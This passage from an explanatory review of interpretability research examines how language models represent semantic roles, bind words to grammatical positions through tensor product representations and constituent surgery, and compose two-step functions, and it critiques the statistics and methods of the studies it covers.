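| Layer 12, head 2 | 8 of 8 | Integrating information late in the network |
| Layer 14, head 5 | 7 of 8 | Refining the prediction just before the output |

The edge scores are evidence that these heads matter for the task, but the proposed functions are conjectures. The researchers inferred them mostly from where the heads are and what they connect to. They also suggest that a head in layer 3 detects instrument markers, although the same head appears in the circuits for source and time.

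The head in layer 12 may have a simpler function, which is to move information about the preposition to the last token. The example prompts end in "the", and the model makes its prediction at that position, so it needs this information from the previous token to choose between "office" and "truck". A head that moved it would appear in all eight circuits even if it had nothing to do with semantic roles. One could test this by copying the head's output between prompts that have different prepositions but the same role, such as "in the" and "near the". If the head carries only the role, the swap should change very little.

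Aljaafari and colleagues sort the circuits into four types and explain the differences by how much processing each role needs. The path and goal circuits have few heads, which they attribute to matching fixed expressions. The beneficiary and time circuits have the most, which they attribute to resolving ambiguity. These explanations came after the results, and similar reasoning could have explained the opposite pattern. They call the complexity of the time circuit surprising, because time expressions often use a small set of markers.

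The researchers checked one rival explanation, that circuit size depends on how often a role's prepositions occur in the training data. In a sample of 5,000 documents, the frequencies ranged from 518 per million tokens for topic to 5,499 for location. No correlation with circuit properties was significant, and the largest was 0.43. But with only eight roles, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Location and time provide better evidence against the frequency explanation, because they have almost the same frequency but quite different numbers of heads.

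### Overlap between roles

The paper also reports that the circuits for different roles overlap little, and presents this as evidence that each role has its own mechanism. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

The diagrams don't fit this well. The instrument and location circuits each have 20 nodes, four of which are heads, and they share the heads in layers 12 and 14. The other 16 nodes in each circuit must come from a pool of at most 18: the 16 MLPs, the input and the output. The circuits must then share at least 14 of these. Including the two shared heads, they have at least 16 nodes in common out of at most 24 distinct nodes, an overlap of 67% or more. The overlap analysis may have selected the nodes differently.

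Low overlap between the instrument and location circuits may not show that the two roles use different mechanisms. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and found little overlap even among tasks that all concern linguistic form, so low overlap may be the usual result for any two tasks. That study also tested whether one task's circuit can perform another task, which would be a more informative comparison for semantic roles. If the instrument circuit could also predict locations, the two roles would presumably share a mechanism even if their circuits had few nodes in common.

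### Overlap between models

Aljaafari and colleagues report that 24–51% of components overlap across models and conclude that larger models reuse similar components but connect them differently. An earlier version of the preprint reported overlaps of 24–59% for nodes and 12–17% for edges.

It is unclear what it means for two models to share a head. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect head 5 in layer 14 of Pythia-1B to have the same function as head 5 in layer 14 of LLaMA-1B. The models also differ in the number of heads per layer, with 32 in LLaMA-1B and eight in Pythia-1B.

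MLPs can account for much of the overlap. The comparison uses each model's top 30 nodes, and both of these models have 16 layers. If both sets contained all 16 MLPs and had no heads in common, the overlap would be:

16 / (30 + 30 − 16) = 16 / 44 ≈ 36%

The comparisons with Pythia-14M are even less informative. That model has six layers with four heads and one MLP each, or 30 components in total, so its "top 30" can include all of them.

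The researchers also compared the overall shape of the circuits' wiring using the eigenvalues of each graph's Laplacian matrix, which do not depend on node labels. In the earlier version, these eigenvalues were very similar for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. This is a better way to compare models, but it needs a baseline, because circuits for unrelated tasks might look just as similar after the same cut to their 50 strongest edges.

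### Binding to the verb or a link between preposition and noun

A model can pass the COMPASS test without identifying the role each noun plays in the event. It could have learned that "with the" often comes before tools and vehicles, and "to the" before places. The target nouns make this strategy more effective because the researchers chose them to be typical of one role and unlikely in the others.

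Like other forms of patching, COMPASS also misses any processing that the two prompts share. Δu is exactly zero for every component at "courier", "delivered" and "package", and edges that start there also score zero. A head that combined "delivered" with "package" could be essential for understanding the sentence and still be missing from the circuit. Heads at the preposition or the final "the" could take information from the verb, but the edge scores do not distinguish this from a response to the preposition alone.

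*The signal is coming from inside the noun phrase!* (Li, Lynch and van Schijndel, 2026) presents a method for finding which parts of a sentence let a model infer properties such as whether a participant instigated the event. As the title indicates, they traced the signal to the noun phrase itself, which suggests that nouns provide much of the evidence about roles. This is plausible, since "the truck" is a likely instrument for many verbs.

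Aljaafari and colleagues respond to a version of this objection with a paraphrase test. They varied the prepositions, using "in the", "at the" and "near the" in the location prompts and "with the", "using the" and "by the" in the instrument prompts. They kept the prompts for which Pythia-1B still predicted the original target, then measured how well the original circuits worked on them.

| Role | Faithfulness, original prompts | Faithfulness, paraphrases | Top-20 share, paraphrases |
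|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 0.636 | 0.657 | 92.5% |
| Location | 0.784 | 0.731 | 92.0% |

The circuits evidently don't depend on one particular preposition, which is evidence for some abstraction. The researchers also conclude that the circuits encode the binding of participants to the predicate, but the test can't show that because the verb never changes. A model with separate associations from "in the", "at the" and "near the" to "kitchen" could pass the test, especially if the same components handle all three.

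They also take the stable top-20 share as a sign that the important components remain the same, but two completely different sets of 20 nodes could each hold 92% of attribution. The test design included a direct comparison of the nodes, and its result would be more useful here.

A test of binding should keep the preposition and change the verb. "The chef cut the meat with the" calls for an instrument, such as "knife", while "The chef served the meat with the" is more likely to continue with something that accompanies the meat, such as "sauce". Components that distinguish these prompts must respond to the verb or to something computed from it. The prompts are the same length, so COMPASS could use them without changes to the method.

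### Role circuits during training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had already tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. COMPASS does this for semantic roles. It rescores the edges and selects a new circuit at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

Aljaafari and colleagues found that the structure of the circuits changed fairly smoothly during training. Pythia-1B's circuits had 29 to 54 nodes early in training and 31 to 36 at the end. They looked for sudden transitions by fitting two straight lines to the top-20 share over time and estimating where the lines met. These estimates were very uncertain. For the path role, the estimate was step 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from step 128 to step 128,000.

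They take this as evidence that the circuits develop gradually. An interval that covers most of training rules out a clear, sharp transition in this measure, but either gradual change or noisy data could produce such an interval.

Faithfulness was much less stable. For the instrument role, it started high, fell sharply and then levelled off. For the beneficiary role, it jumped at step 50,000, then dropped and partly recovered. The researchers suggest that a circuit can be fully formed while the model temporarily makes little use of it.

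The measure might also explain the swings. Early in training, the full model probably gets few prompts right, so the denominator M(E) − M(∅) is close to zero and small changes in accuracy can change the ratio a lot. Accuracy also depends only on the top prediction. If the probability of "truck" falls from 21% to 19% and another word is at 20%, the answer goes from right to wrong even though the model has hardly changed. Repeating the analysis with the probability of the target word instead of accuracy would show how much of the instability remains.

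### Whether structure comes before need

The paper concludes that circuits settle into a stable structure before the model needs them. It defines two times to test this. The structure has settled when the top 20 nodes overlap by at least 60% between checkpoints, twice in a row. The circuit is necessary once removing it consistently harms performance. The results for Pythia-1B are:

| Role | Structure settled at step | Necessary from step |
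|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | 50,000 | Never |
| Instrument | 128 | 32 |
| Location | 128 | 128 |
| Time | 5,000 | 512 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Path | 1,000 | 64 |
| Source | 5,000 | 512 |
| Topic | 5,000 | 512 |

In this table, the location circuit settles and becomes necessary at the same time, and the other six become necessary before they settle. The claim that circuits settle first seems to come from an earlier version of the preprint, in which the instrument and location circuits settled at step 8. The later version has new times and its text describes necessity as coming early, but its list of contributions still has the original order. The claim does fit three of the four roles with timings in Pythia-14M, where the time circuit, for example, settled at step 512 and became necessary at step 71,000.

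Neither measure is reliable at step 128, when the model has completed less than 0.1% of its training. Its weights have changed little between neighbouring checkpoints, so the top nodes would probably be similar across them whether or not a role circuit existed.

A goal circuit that is necessary at step 0, when the model's weights are still random, is even harder to explain. The result may come from how necessity is defined. The main text describes switching the circuit off, but one version of the definition in the appendix requires only that the circuit alone does worse than the full model at two consecutive checkpoints. Almost any incomplete circuit would meet that condition, which shows that a circuit is insufficient rather than that it is necessary.

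Despite these problems, the beneficiary result suggests that a model does not always depend on a compact circuit with high attribution scores. By the end of training, the circuit's top 20 nodes hold 90.6% of its attribution, yet removing the circuit never did enough damage to pass the researchers' threshold. They describe it as helpful but not provably necessary. Other components may be able to predict beneficiaries when the circuit is removed.

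### Semantic roles in larger models

Griffiths and Musolesi (May 2026) found in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* that role information becomes more distributed as models grow, which seems to conflict with the COMPASS result.

Their task is closer to understanding a whole sentence. The model receives a question about an event, such as "Who took a walk?", followed by a sentence such as "The dog took a long walk in the park", and has to mark the words that answer the question. The question word helps somewhat, since "where" indicates a place. But distinguishing who acted from who was acted upon requires information about the verb and word order.

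The researchers trained four models from scratch on Wikipedia text. They then compared an untrained model, a pretrained model with frozen layers, and a fully fine-tuned model. The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Parameters, without embeddings | Untrained layers | Pretrained layers, fixed | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
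| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pretraining raised scores by 12 to 19 points, but the models with fixed layers could still adjust their input embeddings to the task. When the researchers also fixed every embedding except that of the token separating the question from the sentence, the gain from pretraining fell to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two largest models and was not significant in the other two. The layers learn something about roles in pretraining, though much less than the first comparison suggests.

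To find out where this information is, Griffiths and Musolesi picked up to 20 MLP neurons in each layer whose activity was associated with a role, then switched them off. In existing models, the F1 score for that role changed by the following number of points:

| Model | Agent neurons off | Time neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 | – |
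| Pythia-160M | −1.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Switching off random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.4 points. Agent neurons clearly matter less in the larger models, which fits the idea that information about agents is more spread out in them. A simpler explanation is that 20 neurons are a smaller fraction of a wider layer, so the procedure may miss more of the relevant ones. In GPT-2, time neurons matter more in the larger models. In the largest model the researchers trained themselves, switching off the agent neurons raised the agent score from 9.6 to 24.0, but this comes from a single run with a very low starting score.

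They also switched off whole attention layers and MLPs one at a time, and counted how many it took to account for 80% of the total effect on agents. Of their measurements, this count is the most similar to the COMPASS measure.

| Model | Components for 80% | All components | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million parameters | 2.3 | 4 | 58% |
| 3.2 million parameters | 4.7 | 8 | 58% |
| 18.9 million parameters | 6.3 | 12 | 53% |
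| 56.7 million parameters | 7.3 | 16 | 46% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11.3 | 24 | 47% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21.3 | 48 | 44% |

As models get larger, the number of components needed rises but their share of the model falls slightly, so whether larger models are more distributed depends on the measure. Each layer of GPT-2 Medium has only two components, so those needed must come from at least 11 of its 24 layers. As in the COMPASS diagrams, the processing covers much of the network's depth.

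The COMPASS figures show a similar pattern. For the four main roles, 95% of a circuit's attribution came from 15 to 18 nodes in Pythia-14M and 23 to 28 in Pythia-410M. That is at least half of the smaller model's 30 components but only 6–7% of the larger model's 408. The share falls much more steeply than in Griffiths and Musolesi's results, but COMPASS kept 200 edges regardless of model size, which limits how many nodes a circuit can have. If a larger model spread a role over hundreds of components, this limit would hide most of them.

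## Changing which word fills which role inside a sentence vector

COMPASS looks for the components that respond to a role, but it does not address how a vector can record which word has which role, as a model must do to tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Two studies from August 2026 test an old formula for this. If the formula is right, a researcher can subtract one term from a vector, add another, and make the model behave as though a word had changed roles.

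These studies use "role" more broadly, to mean any position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence, the third item of a list or the second number in a sum. The subject is a grammatical position, not a semantic role. The doctor is the agent in both "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer was helped by the doctor", but is the subject only in the first.

### The binding problem

Because addition ignores word order, the word vectors of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of attaching each item to its position.

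One solution is to use a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. The sums then differ, but a model with 50,000 words and 20 positions would need a million vectors, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. A model that could combine any word vector with any position vector by a general rule would need only 50,020.

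### Tensor product representations

Paul Smolensky proposed such a rule in 1987 and developed it in a longer paper in 1990. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The rule binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector. The result is a grid of numbers called the outer product, written f ⊗ r. Adding the grids for all the filler-role pairs gives a tensor product representation of the whole structure.

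In this invented example, which leaves out the verb, the fillers are cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1).

| | First row of grid | Second row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| **Cats chase dogs** | (4, 3) | (3, 1) |
| dogs ⊗ subject | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cats ⊗ object | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
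| **Dogs chase cats** | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |

The first column of both totals is (4, 3), the plain sum of the two word vectors. The second columns differ, so the two sentences have different grids.

Recovering a filler is called unbinding. It needs a vector whose product with the chosen role is 1 and with every other role is 0. For the subject, that vector is (1, −1), because 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Multiplying each row of the "cats chase dogs" grid by it gives:

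(4 × 1 + 3 × (−1), 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 2) = cats

The unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1), which returns (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Linear independence requires each role vector to have at least as many entries as there are roles.

A model's internal vector is a list, not a grid, so researchers flatten the grid, multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

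sentence vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W usually spreads each binding over all the vector's entries, so inspecting single entries would not reveal the binding. If every role vector had just one entry, the formula would reduce to a weighted sum like Liu and Neubig's affine map.

Like that map, the formula never multiplies one word's vector by another's, so it can solve the binding problem without explaining how a model combines the meanings of "small" and "elephant".

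### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn vectors of this kind without any design that makes them do so. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the vectors to be explained.
2. Label each word in each input with a role. Then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
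3. Put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own, and count how often the output is still right.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They trained each of four kinds of network ten times per task. When each role gave a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the whole correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every combination of network and task.

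Extra parameters alone don't explain this. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21, but it did worse every time. Giving all letters the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, failed on these tasks but worked fairly well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

### Sentence vectors at the full stop

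For language models, McCoy and colleagues examined the vector at the full stop because it is the first position where a left-to-right model can have information about the complete sentence. They took vectors from five layers, ranging from the first to the last, in each of seven models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B.

They trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. Then they gave this decoder the formula's vector instead.

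| Text before the full stop | Exact reconstruction, real vector | Exact reconstruction, formula's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences ("The spy helped the poet") | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of three to five nouns | Mostly above 85% | About the same |
| Sentences of varied structure | Mostly above 50% | Often much higher |

For the varied sentences, the decoder scored 71% on real vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% on vectors built by the formula. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model has a symbolic structure but implements it imperfectly, while the formula produces a clean version. This is plausible, but the formula also starts from the correct words and roles, and the fitting averages out whatever else the real vectors contain. The researchers acknowledge that the formula's vectors can therefore include information that is missing from the model's own or hard to recover from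 them.

The simple sentences could be reconstructed perfectly even from the first layer, where the model is unlikely to have worked out the event yet. Attention heads had probably copied the three words to the full stop in a form that preserved their order. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also implies that the vector at a prompt's last token almost always identifies the entire prompt, so reconstructing a sentence from that vector is weak evidence that the model has composed the sentence's meaning.

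For the varied sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammatical position, even when the decoder's task was to write out a syntax tree. This also suggests that, at the full stop, these models keep something closer to a record of the words in order than to an analysis of who did what.

### Replacing the vectors for a whole input

The decoder is not part of the language model, so these results don't show that the model uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues addressed this in GPT-OSS by replacing its vectors with the formula's at every token and every layer, for the part of the input that varied between prompts. The model then had to write its answer from the replacements.

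The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting: active to passive, past to present tense, and statement to question. In the most successful version of the formula, each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combines two positions, so in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, from the verb".

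With its own vectors, GPT-OSS scored 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks. With the formula's vectors, its average score on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. The part of the model that produces the answer can evidently work with vectors that have this structure.

The experiment gives little evidence about where in the network composition happens, because the researchers' parsing rules determined each word's role and the formula used the same roles at every layer, including the input. McCoy and colleagues think the layers probably differ in what they encode, but a formula can succeed even if it includes information that a given layer lacks. Fitting each layer with progressively simpler sets of roles would show at which layer the grammatical information first becomes necessary.

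### Word and role combinations missing from the fit

A close fit doesn't establish that a model binds words to roles by a general rule. The simple sentences used 96 words (80 nouns and 16 verbs), and the filler vectors had 100 entries. Because the vectors had more entries than there were words, the formula can give every pair of word and role an unrelated vector, like a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem with an artificial network that used a random vector for each pair. The formula fitted this network well on familiar pairs but failed completely on new ones.

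To distinguish the two possibilities, they left certain word-role pairs out when fitting the formula. The fitting data might include "scientist" as an object and other nouns as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. If the language model follows a general rule, the formula should predict the missing combination. The language model's own training had no such restriction, so the test measures how regular its vectors are, not whether it can handle new sentences.

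Without a rule, the best strategy is to place the words from familiar pairs and guess the positions of the rest. With n unfamiliar pairs, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs and 0.8% for five.

McCoy and colleagues also added a penalty for using more vector entries than the formula needs, which makes a lookup table harder to learn. The results table shows accuracy on the examples they used to set the penalty's strength.

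| Network and task | Unfamiliar pairs | Guessing | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network, copying | 2 | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| Small transformer with a one-vector bottleneck, interleaving | 2 | 50% | 54% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, full stops | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86–90% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
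| GPT-OSS, Python programs | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, sentence rewriting | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The language models' results at the full stop depend entirely on the penalty. This doesn't undermine them much. A formula with room for a lookup table can fail even if the model follows a rule, but it's hard to see how a formula could reach 86% on five new pairs if the model didn't follow one. Results on separate test examples were similar, with arithmetic again the exception among GPT-OSS's tasks. GPT-OSS may store numbers in their positions less systematically than words, or the chosen roles may not suit arithmetic.

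These tests used fixed templates for the language models to keep information about the missing pair from reaching the formula indirectly, which could happen if "scientist" appeared elsewhere at the same distance from the start of the sentence. But a template also makes "subject" equivalent to "second word", so the results support binding to a position without showing that the position is grammatical.

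### Constituent surgery

If a vector is a sum of bindings, a researcher can change one and leave the others alone. Soulos and colleagues introduced this technique in 2020 under the name constituent surgery. To replace "cats" with "birds" = (2, 5) in the invented example, subtract cats ⊗ subject from the grid and add birds ⊗ subject:

first row: (4, 3) − (1, 0) + (2, 0) = (5, 3)

second row: (3, 1) − (2, 0) + (5, 0) = (6, 1)

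Unbinding the subject now gives (5 − 3, 6 − 1) = (2, 5), the vector for birds, while the object is still (3, 1), the vector for dogs. Surgery computes the change from the fitted formula, whereas activation patching would copy in a vector from another run. Surgery can therefore insert a word without running the model on a sentence that contains it.

In the small letter networks, these edits worked almost every time. In the seven language models, editing the vector at the full stop to change one noun in a list or a two-clause sentence worked nearly as often as the decoder read unedited vectors correctly. But the separate decoder again produced the output, so only the GPT-OSS experiments test a language model's own behaviour.

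For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit with 100 examples of each. The average success rate was 90.3%. Some of the individual results were:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change an item in a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
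| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Most of these rates are above the overall average, so some of the other edits must have worked noticeably less often.

The adjective edits change a word's role. Given "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", the edit would subtract "clever" as the subject's adjective and add it as the object's. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Moving a relative clause is harder because a verb in the answer may have to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun, though GPT-OSS usually made that change.

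Word order might still explain these results, since moving "clever" also changes its place in the sequence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits such as:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

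Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical positions. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should also work in the other. With prepositional phrases like these, matching edits worked 94–100% of the time and mismatched ones at most 7%. With relative clauses, matching edits worked 98–100% of the time, but mismatched ones worked up to 61%. GPT-OSS's vectors therefore reflect grammatical structure, though word order seems to account for part of the effect in some constructions.

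### Where GPT-OSS keeps words and structure

In the surgery experiments, the researchers normally changed "spy" to "astronaut" by editing the vector at "spy" and at every later token. Editing only the changed word's vector worked almost as well. But when they moved a word to a new role, editing only the affected tokens worked much less often. These results suggest that a word's identity is fairly localised at its own position, while information about structure is spread across the sentence.

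They provide less evidence about depth, because the full edits changed all the layers at once. Starting the edit at successively later layers would be more informative, because changing a word's role should no longer affect the answer once the model has finished using the old one.

### How much of the vector the formula explains

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation between vectors that the formula predicts. They tested three embedding models and three ordinary language models. For the ordinary language models, they used the full stop's vector in the last layer to represent the sentence.

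| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because their training doesn't optimise the full stop to represent a sentence. The variation that the formula misses may also be interesting, because it could show how words change each other's contributions. In a fixed template, the subject, verb and object completely determine the vector. The formula can already fit any separate contribution from each word in each role, since there are only 82 words and each filler vector has at least 128 entries. But it can't represent an effect that depends on two words together, such as "see" contributing something different after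 "astronomer" than after "barber".

Such interactions could therefore account for much of the 26–36% of variation that the formula misses in the language models. But imperfect fitting must account for some of the shortfall, because EmbeddingGemma's R² rose from 0.92 to 0.99 in a second experiment with the same settings but fewer sentences. Ordinary regression would find the best additive fit exactly and show how much variation it leaves unexplained.

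That second experiment also tested sentences with at least one new noun-role pair. Their average R² was 0.951, compared with 0.973 for familiar pairs. For sentences, Zhang and McCoy ran this test only on the embedding models.

Unbinding also explains how a linear probe could find the subject of a sentence, because both compute weighted sums of a vector's entries. Zhang and McCoy derived probes from the fitted formula. On Qwen3-8B, the derived probe identified the subject 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a conventionally trained probe.

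### Patches computed from the formula

Zhang and McCoy then used the formula to imitate activation patching. Their prompts differed only in the first subject:

- "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the"
- "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the"

The expected next words are "linguist" and "actor". Instead of copying a vector from the other run, the computed version starts with a vector from a single run and changes the subject by adding or subtracting this difference:

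W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

The researchers did this at every layer and position and compared how far each method changed the answer. The results were almost identical:

| Model | Correlation between methods | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because patching most positions has no effect with either method. OLMo 2 13B has 40 layers and the prompt has 14 tokens, which makes 560 patches. Suppose patching has an effect of 1 at one position per layer and no effect anywhere else. If the effects of the computed patches were 0.1 too high at half of those 40 positions and 0.1 too low at the other half, the correlation would still be about 0.995.

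The mean error is more useful. In the same scenario, if all of OLMo's error came from the one position in 14 that mattered, the average error there would be:

0.00098 × 14 ≈ 0.014

That is still only 1.4% of a full effect, so the positions without an effect can explain much of the high correlation, but probably not the close agreement between the methods. Separate figures for the positions with an effect would settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

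Zhang and McCoy also don't explain how the single formula they trained for each layer handles different positions. The correct change is zero at the first "the", because the vectors in the two runs are identical before the subject appears, but it should be large at the subject itself.

A model could also do the task without representing who saw whom. The second sentence already mentions the student, so the model could answer with the only other occupation in the prompt. The computed patch may change which occupation is available to copy without affecting the model's representation of the event. McCoy and colleagues' edits that move an adjective or a relative clause are better evidence for binding, because the same words remain in the input and only their roles change.

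### From the subject to the final token

Patching works at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers, because attention heads have by then brought the subject's identity to the position where the model predicts the next word.

Aljaafari and colleagues found a similar transfer about 60% of the way through GPT-J's layers. In both cases, the shift shows when information moves, but not necessarily when the model combines it with other information, because copying a word would leave the same trace.

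Zhang and McCoy describe a shift from the subject to the final token, with no intermediate stage at the full stop. If the models had summarised the sentence at the full stop and relied on that summary, patching there should have had a clear effect in the middle layers. At least in this task, the models may take the subject directly from its own position.

### Full stops in different models

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models use the information at punctuation marks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B to answer short reasoning problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

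They set the vectors at the full stops and question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, those tokens were necessary at that layer. They also kept only the punctuation vectors and set all the others to zero. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation was sufficient. In another test, they swapped the vector at the first full stop for one from a different prompt and checked whether the model answered as if the first sentence had changed.

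| Model | Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient | Effect of swapping the first full stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 | Peaks at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Only the first | About 60% at layer 4, about 20% elsewhere |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | Negligible |

The GPT-2 result depends largely on the question mark, which is sufficient on its own in the last five layers. Since the question mark ends the prompt, the model probably produces its answer there, and any final token would look important. Full stops are necessary in GPT-2's layers 0 to 4 but not sufficient. Together with the peak at layer 4 in the swapping test, this suggests that GPT-2 does pass some sentence information through full stops in its early layers.

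Gemma 2 seems to make little use of the vectors at full stops, although McCoy and colleagues could reconstruct simple sentences perfectly from those in Gemma 3. The comparison is indirect, because the models differ in version and size and Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for a different task. But a full stop's vector could easily contain a readable copy of the sentence that the rest of the model mostly doesn't use. Editing only that vector, and measuring the language model's own answer instead of a decoder's, would show how much each model relies on it.

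## Composing functions and abstract rules

Experiments on phrases are difficult because nobody knows in advance what a half-composed meaning should look like inside a model. Two-step tasks avoid this problem because their intermediate result is a known word or number. These tasks have the form g(f(x)), which applies the function f to x and then g to the result. For example, suppose f gives a landmark's country and g gives a country's capital. If x is Taq-i Kisra, a ruined palace in Iraq, then f(x) is "Iraq" and g(f(x)) is "Baghdad".

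### Step-by-step and direct solutions

A model could answer by first working out that the country is Iraq and then recalling its capital. It could also associate the palace directly with Baghdad, without using the country. Baghdad is near the ruins, so texts about the palace often mention it, and the model may have learned the association from them.

Researchers can tell these solutions apart with the logit lens. A language model's final step multiplies its last vector by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. Researchers can then check how highly "Iraq" ranks at each layer. They often measure this by the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second and 0.01 for the hundredth.

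These invented figures show what the two solutions might look like in a 28-layer model:

| After layer | "Iraq", step by step | "Baghdad", step by step | "Iraq", direct | "Baghdad", direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

In the step-by-step solution, "Iraq" peaks before "Baghdad" takes over. In the direct one, it never appears.

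### When the intermediate result appears

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, applied this test to 18 tasks. Some required facts, such as finding the birth year of a song's artist. Others involved translating a word's antonym into Spanish, or adding 10 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" and "1935", followed by a new input. The prompts did not name the functions, because doing so might have pushed the models to work step by step.

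Models often failed the combined task even when they could do both steps separately. On four of the tasks, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed this way in 72% of cases and the 405-billion-parameter version in 39%. GPT-4o did so in 49% of cases, but o4-mini, which can write out intermediate steps before answering, did so in only 18%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

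To study successful answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the 12 tasks with enough correct examples. They kept only examples where the model could also do each step on its own. At every layer, they recorded the intermediate result's highest reciprocal rank across the tokens from the new input onwards.

When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym appeared clearly before the translation. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, although the year was right. The kind of task did not determine whether the intermediate result appeared, because adding 10 and doubling produced a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling. Most individual examples were clear-cut, with the intermediate result's best score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of them.

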